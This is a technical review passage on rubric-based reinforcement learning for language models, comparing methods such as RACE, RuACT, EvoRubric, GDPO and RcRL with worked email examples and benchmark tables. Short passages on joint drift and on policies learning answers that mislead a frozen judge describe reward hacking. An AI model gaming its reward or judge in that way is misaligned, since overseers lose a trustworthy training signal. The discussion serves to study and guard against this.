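A uniform group can mean that the answers are nearly identical or that the rubric doesn't distinguish between different answers. To find out which, RACE measures how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If they are nearly identical, it skips the group. If they differ, it counts the group as a rubric failure, leaves it out of the policy update and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the generator.

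RACE tracks the share of groups whose scores are high and nearly uniform, and switches to the rubric phase when a running average of that share passes a threshold, initially 40%. It switches back when the generator stops improving. The thresholds adjust to keep the phases near 25 and 12 steps, so the method still partly follows a schedule.

During the rubric phase, the generator writes eight rubrics for each saved prompt. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge scores the saved pair with each one. If $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old rubric's score for the first answer minus its score for the second, and $m$ is the same difference under the new rubric, the new rubric's reward is

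$$\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Suppose the old rubric gave two emails 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.85 and 0.80 gets the full reward of 1, and one that gives them 0.80 and 0.85 gets −1. The reward therefore treats the old rubric's order as correct, even though RACE saved the pair because the old rubric barely separated the two emails. If the 0.02 difference was noise, the generator learns to amplify it.

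Under RACE, 24.5% of 32,653 groups had uniform scores, and this share did not trend upward. After 500 policy updates it was 22.4%, compared with 44% on the fixed schedule, although the two figures come from different sets of prompts. The average spread of scores within a group still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, so RACE slowed the loss of signal but did not stop it.

The study also looked at why groups became uniform. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the uniform groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. The paper concludes that the policy had come to satisfy all the criteria. But a lenient judge would produce the same pattern, and this small judge gave every answer at least 0.8 in three-quarters of all groups. The judge also returns one score for the whole rubric, so the figures can't show whether there are individual criteria that no answer meets.

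### Splitting a criterion that every answer meets

*RuACT* (2026) measures the two kinds of inactive criteria separately and treats them differently. While Qwen3-4B trained on medical prompts, 36% of criteria were saturated and 25% were unreached, and three-quarters of the groups contained both kinds.

RuACT splits a saturated criterion into finer ones, called children. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B proposes up to five from the prompt and the original criterion, without seeing the answers. The judge, Qwen3-32B, then checks each child against the group's eight answers, and RuACT keeps up to three that some answers meet and others don't. If too few qualify, the proposer gets one more try with feedback on the rejected children.

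The children share the original criterion's weight. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ out of a total of $W$ and has $m$ children, it adds

$$\frac{w_k}{W}\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{ik}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}v_{ic}\right]$$

to the reward of answer $i$, where $v_{ik}$ and $v_{ic}$ are the verdicts on the original criterion and on child $c$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the original criterion keeps half its weight.

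Criterion A, "states the new date", has a weight of 3, and all four emails meet it. Suppose the proposer suggests three children:

- "gives the new date in the first two sentences", which emails 2 and 3 meet
- "gives the original date for comparison", which only email 2 meets
- "names the month", which all four meet

The filter removes the last one. A keeps a weight of 1.5, and each remaining child gets 0.75.

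| Email | A (1.5) | Date early (0.75) | Original date (0.75) | Points from B, C and D | Reward | Advantage | Advantage before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | not met | not met | 3 | 0.563 | +0.88 | +1.51 |
| 2 | met | met | met | 1 | 0.5 | +0.24 | −0.90 |
| 3 | met | met | not met | 2 | 0.531 | +0.56 | +0.30 |
| 4 | met | not met | not met | 1 | 0.313 | −1.69 | −0.90 |

Emails 2 and 4 are no longer tied, and training now reinforces email 2. Whether this is an improvement depends on the child criteria. A client would probably like to see the date early, but may not need the original date repeated. At least the split can't give these details more than half of A's weight. A still guards against omitting the date because RuACT reassesses every criterion in each group. If one email omits the date, A is no longer saturated and regains its full weight of 3.

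A control experiment shows why the content of the children matters. The study used 300 groups of fresh answers and compared the reward's rankings with an independent judge's:

| Scoring | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With children | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled child criteria separated the most answers but made the ranking worse, so separating more answers doesn't necessarily improve it. Of 93,523 proposed criteria, 64% gave the same verdict on all eight answers, and RuACT kept only 21%.

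### Teaching a criterion that no answer meets

An unreached criterion often describes something the policy can do but rarely does without being asked. *RuACT* tested 100 such criteria on an untrained Qwen3-4B, which met the criterion in 1.1% of fresh answers. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised this rate to 91.3%, while generic instructions raised it to only 3.4%. Extra sampling is a slow alternative, since even 64 answers produced a success for only 21% of unreached criteria.

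For criterion C, RuACT adds "offers a remedy" to the prompt, and a frozen copy of the current policy writes one more email. The method uses this guidance only if the new email's total reward is higher than that of every ordinary email. An email that meets all four criteria would pass, because its reward of 1 is higher than email 1's 0.75. An email that offers a remedy but omits the cause and runs too long would score 0.625 and fail.

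The policy doesn't copy the guided email. Instead, RuACT takes the best ordinary email and computes two sets of next-word probabilities at each position: $q_t$ from the frozen copy, which sees the criterion, and $p_t$ from the policy, which doesn't. It then adds a small penalty for the difference between them:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}D_{\text{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

where $M$ is the set of positions and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The policy thus learns to write more as it would if someone had asked for a remedy.

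Teaching and splitting had a modest effect on the 931 initially unreached criteria that the study tracked. After ordinary GRPO, the policy met 35.0% of them in at least one of eight answers. This rose to 38.8% with teaching and to 42.9% with teaching and splitting combined. The check on total reward also seems useful, because removing it lowered the HealthBench score from 38.6 to 37.5 when RuACT used teaching alone.

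*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also compares answers written with and without the rubric in the prompt. It uses the difference to diagnose the policy's ability on each criterion and adjusts the rubric accordingly.

### Gains over fixed rubrics

The table compares each method with a fixed-rubric run. The scores come from different tests, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

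| Method and policy | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric | Writer of the fixed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 63.2 | People |
| EvoRubric, Qwen3-8B | 52.9 | 56.3 | The untrained policy |
| RACE, Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 73.0 | GPT-4.1 |
| RuACT, Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 59.1 | GPT-4o and o3-mini |

None of the fixed-rubric runs used as much computation as the method it was compared with. RACE and its baselines each made 500 policy updates, but RACE also updated its generator 200 times, using 512 new rubrics and 1,024 calls to the judge each time. RuACT uses the same number of training steps as the fixed-rubric run but needs extra inference for the guided answers and the children. OnlineRubrics needs extra computation to generate the control policy's answers and call o3-mini.

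EvoRubric's fixed baseline is also weak. Its rubrics have two to eight criteria, while the changing rubric can add ten stored criteria and several new ones. No experiment used a fixed rubric of the same length. When experts wrote the fixed rubric, the 8B policy's HealthBench score rose from 38.9 to 41.8, nearly as high as with GPT-4.1's changing criteria. EvoRubric still scored higher, at 44.6 starting from the experts' rubric and 45.1 starting from the model's.

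Human preference for EvoRubric was less clear. Three annotators compared answers to 50 medical prompts. EvoRubric won 21 and lost 14 against the version with an untrained generator, and won 24 and lost 19 against the version with GPT-4.1. Its answers were more concise and relevant but less complete.

RACE's gain depends on its settings. Lowering the target share of skipped groups from 20% to 10%, or shortening the target phases, reduced its average from 73.0 to 71.4, close to the fixed rubric's 71.0. The baseline results come from earlier reports. Most of the tests have checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about open-ended writing.

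The RuACT study tests a version of GRPO that leaves the criteria unchanged but discards groups in which every answer earns the same total reward and samples others. It averaged 47.8 on the two medical tests, compared with 45.6 for ordinary GRPO and 48.2 for RuACT. Most of RuACT's gain on those tests is therefore available without changing the rubric. With Qwen3-4B, splitting alone and reweighting both scored 57.3 on the full set of four tests, but with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, splitting alone scored higher (47.0 against 45.3). All of these results come from one random seed.

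### Comparing scores over time

In the RuACT example, email 1's reward fell from 0.75 to 0.56 although its text hadn't changed. A reward curve from such a run reflects changes in both the policy and the rubric, so it can't show whether the policy is improving.

GRPO's updates remain valid as long as the judge scores the whole group with the same version of the rubric. *RARE* (2026) replaces saturated criteria with new ones that capture remaining differences, and it keeps the scores consistent by scoring the same answers again before the policy trains on them. Changing the rubric is a more serious problem for methods that compare rewards with a user's history, such as P-GRPO and PARPO. If a manager's past emails averaged 0.8 under an easier rubric, better emails could score below that average under a harder one, and training would discourage them.

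*RARE* also keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points for each one constant, so that rewards always run from 0 to 1. But a score of 0.8 on harder criteria still means something different from 0.8 on the original ones, so a developer needs a fixed rubric to measure progress. Rezaei and colleagues scored held-out prompts with only the human-written criteria throughout training, and Guan and colleagues plotted progress on EvoRubric's original criteria.

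### Joint drift of rubric and policy

A more serious risk is that the rubric and the policy change together in the wrong direction. The generator could learn to write criteria that the judge likes to see applied, and the policy could learn to satisfy them, while answers get no better for the user. How likely this is depends on who writes the criteria and what holds them in place:

| Method | What triggers a change | Who writes the criteria | What screens them | What stays fixed |
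|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Every training step | o3-mini | Removal of duplicates | Human-written criteria and judge |
| DR Tulu | New answers | GPT-4.1 | Removal of uninformative criteria | Generator |
| EvoRubric | Each return to a prompt | The policy | Verifier, separation and agreement | Original criteria, verifier and judge |
| RACE | High, nearly uniform scores | The policy | Reward for keeping the old order of saved pairs | Judge |
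| RuACT | A saturated criterion | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Separation of current answers | Original criteria, their total weight and judge |

The risk is greatest in EvoRubric and RACE, where training changes the model that writes the criteria. Guan and colleagues tested for drift by having three annotators check the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts after each epoch. The table shows the share of criteria the annotators found invalid.

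| Version | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with verifier | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 14B with verifier | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| 8B without verifier | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The verifier prevented most, but not all, of the drift. Few criteria were invalid with the verifier (2 out of 185 in the first epoch and 8 out of 157 in the fourth), but the number rose at both model sizes. The stored criteria also became more repetitive. In the 8B pool, the share of criteria that were valid, distinct and not already in the original rubric fell from 89% to 75%.

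Without the verifier, the 8B policy scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, below the untrained model's 49.3. Testing only on HealthBench, the source of the policy's medical training prompts, would have missed this decline, because the policy scored 43.1 there, still well above the 38.9 for a fixed rubric.

The verifier is a copy of the model that writes the criteria, and its verdicts agreed with the annotators' only 78.5% of the time at the 8B size. Training rewards the generator for writing criteria that the verifier accepts, so errors that the verifier can't recognise may accumulate. The reward for agreement between sets doesn't solve this, because one model writes all four sets and can make the same mistake in each. A natural next test would be to use a stronger verifier from another model family.

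RACE has no check on validity, yet its rubrics apparently became better at identifying good answers. On RewardBench2, a test of choosing the best answer, rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 26.2, GPT-4.1's scored 36.6 and RACE's scored 49.2, all when applied by the small judge used in training. This is evidence against harmful drift, although some of the improvement may come from the rubrics adapting to that judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, RACE's rubrics still beat EvoLM's, by 65.7 to 63.4.

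However, a high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a good training signal. A conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench2 but produced the weakest policy in the RACE study, with an average of 63.5. Drift may also take longer to appear than these experiments lasted. EvoRubric trained for four epochs and RACE for 700 steps, while Mei and colleagues' larger policy collapsed only in its fifth round of training on its own criteria.

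## Normalising each criterion's scores within a group

After settling on criteria and weights, a developer still has to choose how to combine the verdicts for a group of answers. Ordinary GRPO adds up each answer's points and then normalises the totals. The alternative is to normalise the verdicts on each criterion and then add them up. Both methods use the same judge calls, but they give the criteria different amounts of influence.

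### Before or after the sum

As before, $v_{ik}$ is the verdict on answer $i$ for criterion $k$, $p_k$ is the criterion's pass rate in the group and $w_k$ is its weight. The advantage in ordinary GRPO is

$$A_i=\frac{1}{s}\sum_k w_k\,(v_{ik}-p_k)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers' total points. Normalising each criterion first gives

$$\hat A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{v_{ik}-p_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad \sigma_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

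Ordinary GRPO divides every criterion's term by the same number. Normalising each criterion's scores first divides each term by that criterion's own standard deviation instead. Saturated and unreached criteria contribute nothing under either method.

For the four late-project emails, only B (the cause, weight 2) and D (the word limit, weight 1) are active. The "rescaled" column shows the totals divided by their standard deviation, to make them comparable with the ordinary advantages.

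| Email | B | D | Weighted total | Rescaled | Ordinary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.58 | +2.58 | +1.57 | +1.51 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.42 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1 | −1.73 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.30 |
| 4 | −1 | +0.58 | −1.42 | −0.87 | −0.90 |

Normalising removes almost half the advantage of email 3, which gives the cause but runs too long. Giving the cause is worth twice as much as keeping to the word limit in the plain sum, but only 1.7 times as much after normalising, because just one email exceeded the limit.

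The plain sum doesn't show which criteria earned the points. Suppose email 4 also offers the client a discount and so meets C, "offers a remedy". It now has 6 points, the same as email 1, so ordinary GRPO gives both the same advantage. Normalising each criterion's scores before adding them gives email 4 a total of +2.04 and email 1 +1.42, because only email 4 offers a remedy. The policy may then learn sooner to offer remedies.

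Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed this approach for training with several separate rewards, such as correctness and length. They point out that ordinary GRPO loses information in another way. In a group of two answers with two yes-or-no rewards, if one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. GDPO then normalises across the whole training batch rather than within the group, which preserves this difference.

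Another example in the paper fails to show a difference between GDPO and ordinary GRPO. Of three answers, two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. GDPO does too, contrary to the paper's claim, because the normalised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel when added. With three or more criteria, the scores need not cancel.

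### Amplifying rare verdicts

After normalisation, the gap between meeting and missing a yes-or-no criterion is $1/\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$. The gap is 2 when half the group meets the criterion, and about 3.0 when one answer in eight meets it or one in eight misses it. In a group of 64, a single success or failure produces a gap of about 8.

This makes rare mistakes by the judge more harmful. For example, if the judge mistakes an apology in email 4 for a remedy, the totals are the same as with the discount, and one of the two worst emails gets the highest score.

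Such mistakes can be common even with a good judge. Suppose five of a rubric's ten criteria are inactive and the judge gets 1% of verdicts wrong. With eight answers, the judge gives 40 verdicts on the inactive criteria and has a 33% chance of getting at least one wrong. A single mistake gives an inactive criterion the largest possible gap.

Normalising also counteracts POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that divide the group evenly. If a developer set each criterion's weight in proportion to its standard deviation and then normalised, the two steps would cancel out.

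*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes several safeguards. A criterion counts only if its reliability is at least 0.8, at least six answers have valid scores, and the standard deviation is more than 5% of the score range. Normalised scores are also limited to between −5 and 5. The standard deviation rule and the score limit may help with graded scores, but they have no effect on yes-or-no verdicts in a group of eight, where an active criterion's standard deviation is at least 0.33 and no normalised score exceeds 2.65. Only the reliability rule might catch the mistaken apology. A developer could also set a minimum for the standard deviation used in the division. A minimum of 0.4, for example, would limit the gap to 2.5.

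*MatrixReward* (2026) instead divides each criterion's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, without subtracting the mean. In a group of eight answers with yes-or-no verdicts, the gap between meeting and failing the criterion is 0.5 if four answers meet it, 1 if only one does and 0.38 if only one fails. This amplifies a rare success more than normalising does, but it reduces the penalty when one answer fails a criterion that the others meet.

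Normalising can also inflate graded scores. If seven emails get no credit for a remedy and one gets half credit for a vague promise, normalising treats the half credit as full credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also stretches scores within a group, but never moves a whole group across the threshold for passing a criterion.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Normalising first changes the ranking only because it divides by each criterion's standard deviation. Subtracting the means separately makes no difference.

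Liu and colleagues tested the effect of division in training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The model received one reward from −3 to 3 for the correctness of its calls and another of 0 or 1 for using the right format. The scores are means of five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
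| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The relative importance of the two rewards within a group is the same in both versions of GRPO, so the complete failure on format probably comes from how strongly different groups affect training. When all the answers in a group are equally correct, only the format separates them. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that small difference. Without the division, groups whose correctness scores differ by several points can outweigh it.

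GDPO may help less with rubrics, because part of its benefit here could come from putting a six-point reward and a one-point reward on the same scale, and yes-or-no verdicts already share one. The gains also depended on the task. When DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on programming problems with three rewards, the GDPO and GRPO versions passed almost the same share of tests, although the GDPO version's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often. Normalising general quality and personal preference separately, as PARPO does, also brought almost no gain.

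Normalising doesn't stop easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one. Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights didn't reliably help either. With DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers were too long. Giving that reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. For the emails, a developer could award the point for brevity only if the email states the new date.

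### Normalising groups of criteria

*APE* (2026) uses GDPO when a vision-language model scores images on separate test points, which is close to using a rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) applies the idea to rubrics directly, but normalises broad dimensions instead of single criteria. GPT-5.4 assigns each criterion to a dimension, such as factual reliability or communication style. The paper's method, FRDA, calculates the share of points an answer earns in each dimension and normalises these shares within the group. It then averages the normalised shares with equal weights and normalises the result within the group again.

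The second normalisation removes the difference that GDPO was designed to keep, because the advantages in any group of two answers with different scores are once again always the same size. The equal weights also override the developer's priorities. If A, B and C form one dimension of the email rubric and D, the word limit, forms another, the word limit determines half of the score despite being worth only 1 of the 8 points. Email 3's advantage then falls from +0.30 to −0.80, the lowest of the four.

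FRDA nevertheless did well in tests with Qwen3-4B as the policy and GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table shows averages over the checkpoints from steps 400 to 600. The benchmarks cover chat (Arena-Hard), science (ResearchQA and GPQA-Diamond) and medicine (HealthBench).

| Training reward | Arena-Hard v2.0 | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
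| Ordinary rubric reward | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Half the criteria left out at random | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The gain over the ordinary reward was smallest in medicine, where the criteria were already spread most evenly across dimensions. Leaving out random criteria, without any normalisation, did almost as well there.

In an ablation on Arena-Hard, averaging the dimensions equally without normalising them scored 64.8, lower than the ordinary reward, so equal weights alone don't explain the gain. No run normalised the dimensions and kept their original weights. That test would be more useful to a developer who chose those weights carefully.

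When Xia and colleagues added a score from a learned reward model, normalising the scores before combining them made no difference on Arena-Hard. The result was 78.1 whether they added the new score to the rubric reward before normalising or treated it as another dimension in FRDA. The reward model alone reached 77.1, well above the 72.5 for FRDA without the reward model. Whitening, which here removed the part of the reward model's score that the rubric could already predict, gave the best result, 79.6.

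### Crediting part of an answer

Keeping the criteria separate also makes it possible to give different parts of an answer different advantages.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, do this for questions about images. Gemini-3-Pro wrote rubrics for 50,248 examples, with about seven items each. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, checks each item and, where it can, quotes the sentence that supports its verdict. The advantage of token $t$ is

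$$A_t=0.5\,z(R_{\text{ans}})+0.5\sum_k \rho_k\,z(v_k)\,M_{k,t}$$

Here $z$ normalises a score within the group, $R_{\text{ans}}$ is the reward for a correct final answer, and $\rho_k$ is the item's share of the total weight. $M_{k,t}$ is 1 from the start of the answer to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 after it. If no sentence can be matched, the item's credit applies to the whole answer.

Suppose email 3 gives the cause in its second sentence. The credit for B then applies only to the first two sentences, while the penalty for length applies throughout. Before the factor of 0.5, the rubric contributes about +0.03 for the first two sentences and −0.22 for the rest. The greeting still gets credit for the cause because the method also credits everything before the relevant sentence.

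The policy was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct after further supervised training. The scores are averages over four general and academic benchmarks.

| Reward | How training applies it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Whole answer | 66.25 |
| Final answer and rubric | Summed, whole answer | 67.74 |
| Final answer and rubric | Normalised by item, part of the answer | 68.04 |

Adding the rubric accounts for most of the gain. The last 0.30 points reflect both normalising each item and crediting part of the answer, and other differences may have contributed. The judge could write a long response with a supporting quotation in the last version, but had only eight tokens for its verdict in the summed version. The summed version also counted failed judge calls as zero, while the last version excluded them. Tian and colleagues list a single random seed, and the answer-only run used a different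 batch size, so these results provide little evidence that normalising each item helps.

### Criterion credit for each token

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, report a much larger gain from targeting tokens, without dividing by any standard deviation. Their method splits an answer's ordinary advantage into one credit per criterion, then distributes each credit over the tokens:

$$A_{ik}=\frac{w_k(v_{ik}-p_k)}{W},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_k A_{ik}\,\omega_{ik,t}$$

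$W$ is the total weight. The token weights $\omega_{ik,t}$ average 1 over the answer, so each criterion's average credit stays the same, and rare verdicts have no more influence on the answer's total than in an ordinary sum.

For email 3, B's credit is +0.125 and D's is −0.094. Ordinary GRPO without division gives every token the sum, +0.031, so it reinforces the padding along with the explanation. In CoCA, a token with a weight of 3 for B and 0.5 for D gets +0.33, while one with weights of 0.5 and 2 gets −0.13, so training can reinforce the explanation and discourage the padding. In the medical training runs, up to 54.6% of answers had at least one criterion whose credit had the opposite sign to the answer's overall advantage.

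CoCA compares the policy's next-token probabilities with and without the criterion in the prompt, and gives more weight to tokens where the probabilities change more. This should also work for omissions. If an email leaves out the cause, the probabilities may change most where the cause could have appeared. To save computation, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each answer and spreads the other credits evenly across the answer's tokens.

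The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 55.3 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 60.3 |
| POW3R | 61.1 |
| CoCA | 64.5 |
| CoCA, same token weights for every criterion | 61.7 |
| CoCA, token weights shuffled | 53.1 |

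Using the same token weights for every criterion kept only a third of the gain over the ordinary reward, so separate weights for each criterion seem to matter. Shuffling the weights among the tokens made the policy worse than it was before training. Targeting the wrong tokens can therefore do more harm than targeting none.

The gain remained when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored the same answers (64.8 for CoCA against 61.4 for the ordinary reward). It was about as large with Qwen3-4B (58.0 against 53.9) but smaller with Olmo3-7B-Instruct-SFT (41.5 against 40.2). Zhu and colleagues report one score per method. They also used different settings for medicine and science to control how sharply credit concentrates on a few tokens. They apparently chose these settings using the benchmark scores, which could exaggerate the gain.

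As a check on the token weights, GPT-6 Astra marked the words relevant to a criterion in 1,000 answers. The average change in probabilities was larger for the marked words in 98.8% of cases. But it was at least twice as large in only 47% of medical cases and 62% of science cases, so a good deal of credit still goes to other words. On the medical data, 400 training steps took 38.8 hours with CoCA, slightly more than the 37.4 hours with the ordinary reward.

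## Comparing answers with one another on a single criterion

Normalising can only rescale differences that the judge has already recorded, so it can't help with criterion C, "offers a remedy", which none of the four late-project emails meets. But a judge that sees two of the emails side by side can pick the one that comes closer to offering a remedy.

Suppose email 3 promises to look at ways to make up for the delay, email 1 invites the client to call and discuss it, and emails 2 and 4 do neither. The judge prefers email 3 to the other three, prefers email 1 to emails 2 and 4, and calls those two a tie. An email's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

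| Email | Wins | Ties | Win rate on C | Advantage from C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | −0.94 |

Training can now reinforce the vague promise, and a later group may contain an email that turns it into a real offer.

### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, build the whole reward from such win rates. For criterion $m$ and a group of $G$ answers, the reward of answer $i$ is

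$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}y_{ij}^{(m)}$$

where $y_{ij}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ on that criterion and 0 if not. The formula has no ties, and the accompanying theory assumes that the judge breaks them at random. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result on average, with less noise.

The method, RcRL, doesn't apply the whole rubric at once. It works through the criteria in a fixed order:

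1. Training starts with one criterion. For short stories, this is whether the story fulfils the prompt.
2. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
3. The judge, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, compares every pair of answers on each criterion introduced so far.
4. The method computes each answer's win rate on each criterion and takes a weighted average. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.
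5. The policy trains on these rewards with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
6. After 100 steps, the next criterion joins, until all 13 are in use.

When the third criterion joins, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. By the thirteenth, each older criterion has only 1/24.

An experiment explains the interval of 100 steps. Motwani and colleagues trained separate models on one criterion each for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Comparing answers therefore doesn't stop a policy from overdoing one criterion. Switching to a new criterion limits the damage, and the older criteria stay in the reward so that the policy doesn't forget them.

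### What comparison adds to a verdict

The next table uses win rates for all four email criteria, with the original weights and no curriculum. It assumes that the judge calls a tie on A, B or D whenever both emails meet the criterion or both miss it.

| Email | A (3) | B (2) | C (2) | D (1) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.646 | +1 | +1.51 |
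| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.354 | −1 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 0.646 | +1 | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.354 | −1 | −0.90 |

Everything new in these advantages comes from C. If a judge only repeats its yes-or-no verdicts in the form of comparisons, the win rate on a criterion is

$$\frac12+\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\,(v_{ik}-p_k)$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the verdict and $p_k$ the pass rate. This is the ordinary verdict on a different scale, so it leads to the same advantages in standard GRPO. Comparing answers helps only when the judge can see degrees within "met" or "not met". Unlike dividing by each criterion's standard deviation, it also doesn't enlarge the gap when only one answer meets a criterion.

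The example also shows a drawback of win rates. Email 3 now ties with email 1 because coming first on C makes up for exceeding the word limit, even though email 3 offers the client nothing definite. A win rate depends only on how an email ranks against the others, so a vague promise can score as high on C as a full refund would have in the same group.

### The argument for judging criteria separately

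A developer could instead ask the judge which email is better overall. Motwani and colleagues argue that such a verdict dilutes each criterion. Let $\Delta_m$ be the difference in quality between two answers on criterion $m$. They assume that a judge asked about this criterion alone prefers the first answer with probability

$$p_{\text{crit}}=\sigma(\beta\Delta_m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ describes how sensitive the judge is to differences. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. In an overall comparison, criterion $m$ has only a share $\alpha_m$ of the influence, and the other criteria contribute $Z_m$:

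$$p_{\text{hol}}=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\alpha_m\Delta_m+Z_m)\bigr)$$

The theorem uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a result lets one estimate an unknown quantity. An overall verdict contains this fraction of the information about $\Delta_m$ that a verdict on the criterion alone contains:

$$\alpha_m^2\,\frac{V_{\text{hol}}}{V_{\text{crit}}}$$

Each $V$ is the variance of the verdict, which is largest when the judge is equally likely to prefer either answer. When both comparisons are close, the two variances are nearly equal and the fraction is about $\alpha_m^2$. Criterion C has 2 of the email rubric's 8 points, so its share is 1/4 and the fraction is about 1/16. About 16 overall verdicts would therefore give as much information about the remedies as one direct comparison.

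The theorem assumes that $Z_m$ is known, which favours the overall judge. But it also assumes that the judge is equally sensitive in both kinds of comparison. A judge might find it easy to say which story is better and hard to say which has the subtler theme, which would reduce the benefit of separate comparisons.

The theorem also concerns information about only one criterion, while the reward adds all the criteria together. Under the same model, when all the comparisons are close, ten independent overall verdicts give as much information about the total of ten equally weighted criteria as one verdict on each criterion. The theorem is therefore a good reason to compare criteria separately if the developer wants to emphasise one of them, as RcRL does with the newest criterion. It doesn't show that separate comparisons rank answers better overall for the same number of judge calls.

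Motwani and colleagues also argue that a win rate needs only an ordering. A lenient judge might give two emails 8 and 9 out of 10, and a strict one might give them 3 and 6, but the same email wins in both cases. Judges therefore don't need to give calibrated marks within a criterion, though the problem of scale remains across criteria, since a narrow win on C counts as much as an overwhelming one.

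The theory also describes when a model can improve by judging its own answers. Let the model write two answers and the judge pick one. The expected gain in quality over a single answer is

$$\text{Gap}=\mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two answers, and $\nu$ is how much better than chance the judge is at spotting the better one, with larger differences counting more. For a small, idealised update, training on win rates raises quality in proportion to this gap. Improvement stops if the answers all become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart, and quality falls if the policy learns to write answers that mislead the judge. RcRL's judge is frozen, so it may eventually have to compare answers that are harder to rank than those it could write itself.

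### Results on stories and medical questions

Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 200 story prompts and tested comparison and the curriculum separately. The first two columns below give win rates against the untrained model, and the last gives an absolute score from an 18-question rubric. GPT-5.2 judged all three tests.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
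| Absolute score, whole rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Comparison, no curriculum | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Absolute score, with curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Comparison, with curriculum (RcRL) | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Comparing answers raised the win rate by 12 to 18 points on FictionBench and by 7 to 8 on Creative Writing v3. On LechMazur, where the untrained model scored 77.0, it added less than two points. The two tests with large gains also compare answers in pairs, so they resemble the training reward more closely than LechMazur does. The curriculum helped less consistently and slightly lowered the LechMazur score.

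The results also vary considerably between runs. With three random orders of the criteria, the win rate ranged from 74% to 81% on FictionBench and from 51% to 72% on Creative Writing v3, where the spread is larger than the apparent benefit of comparing answers.

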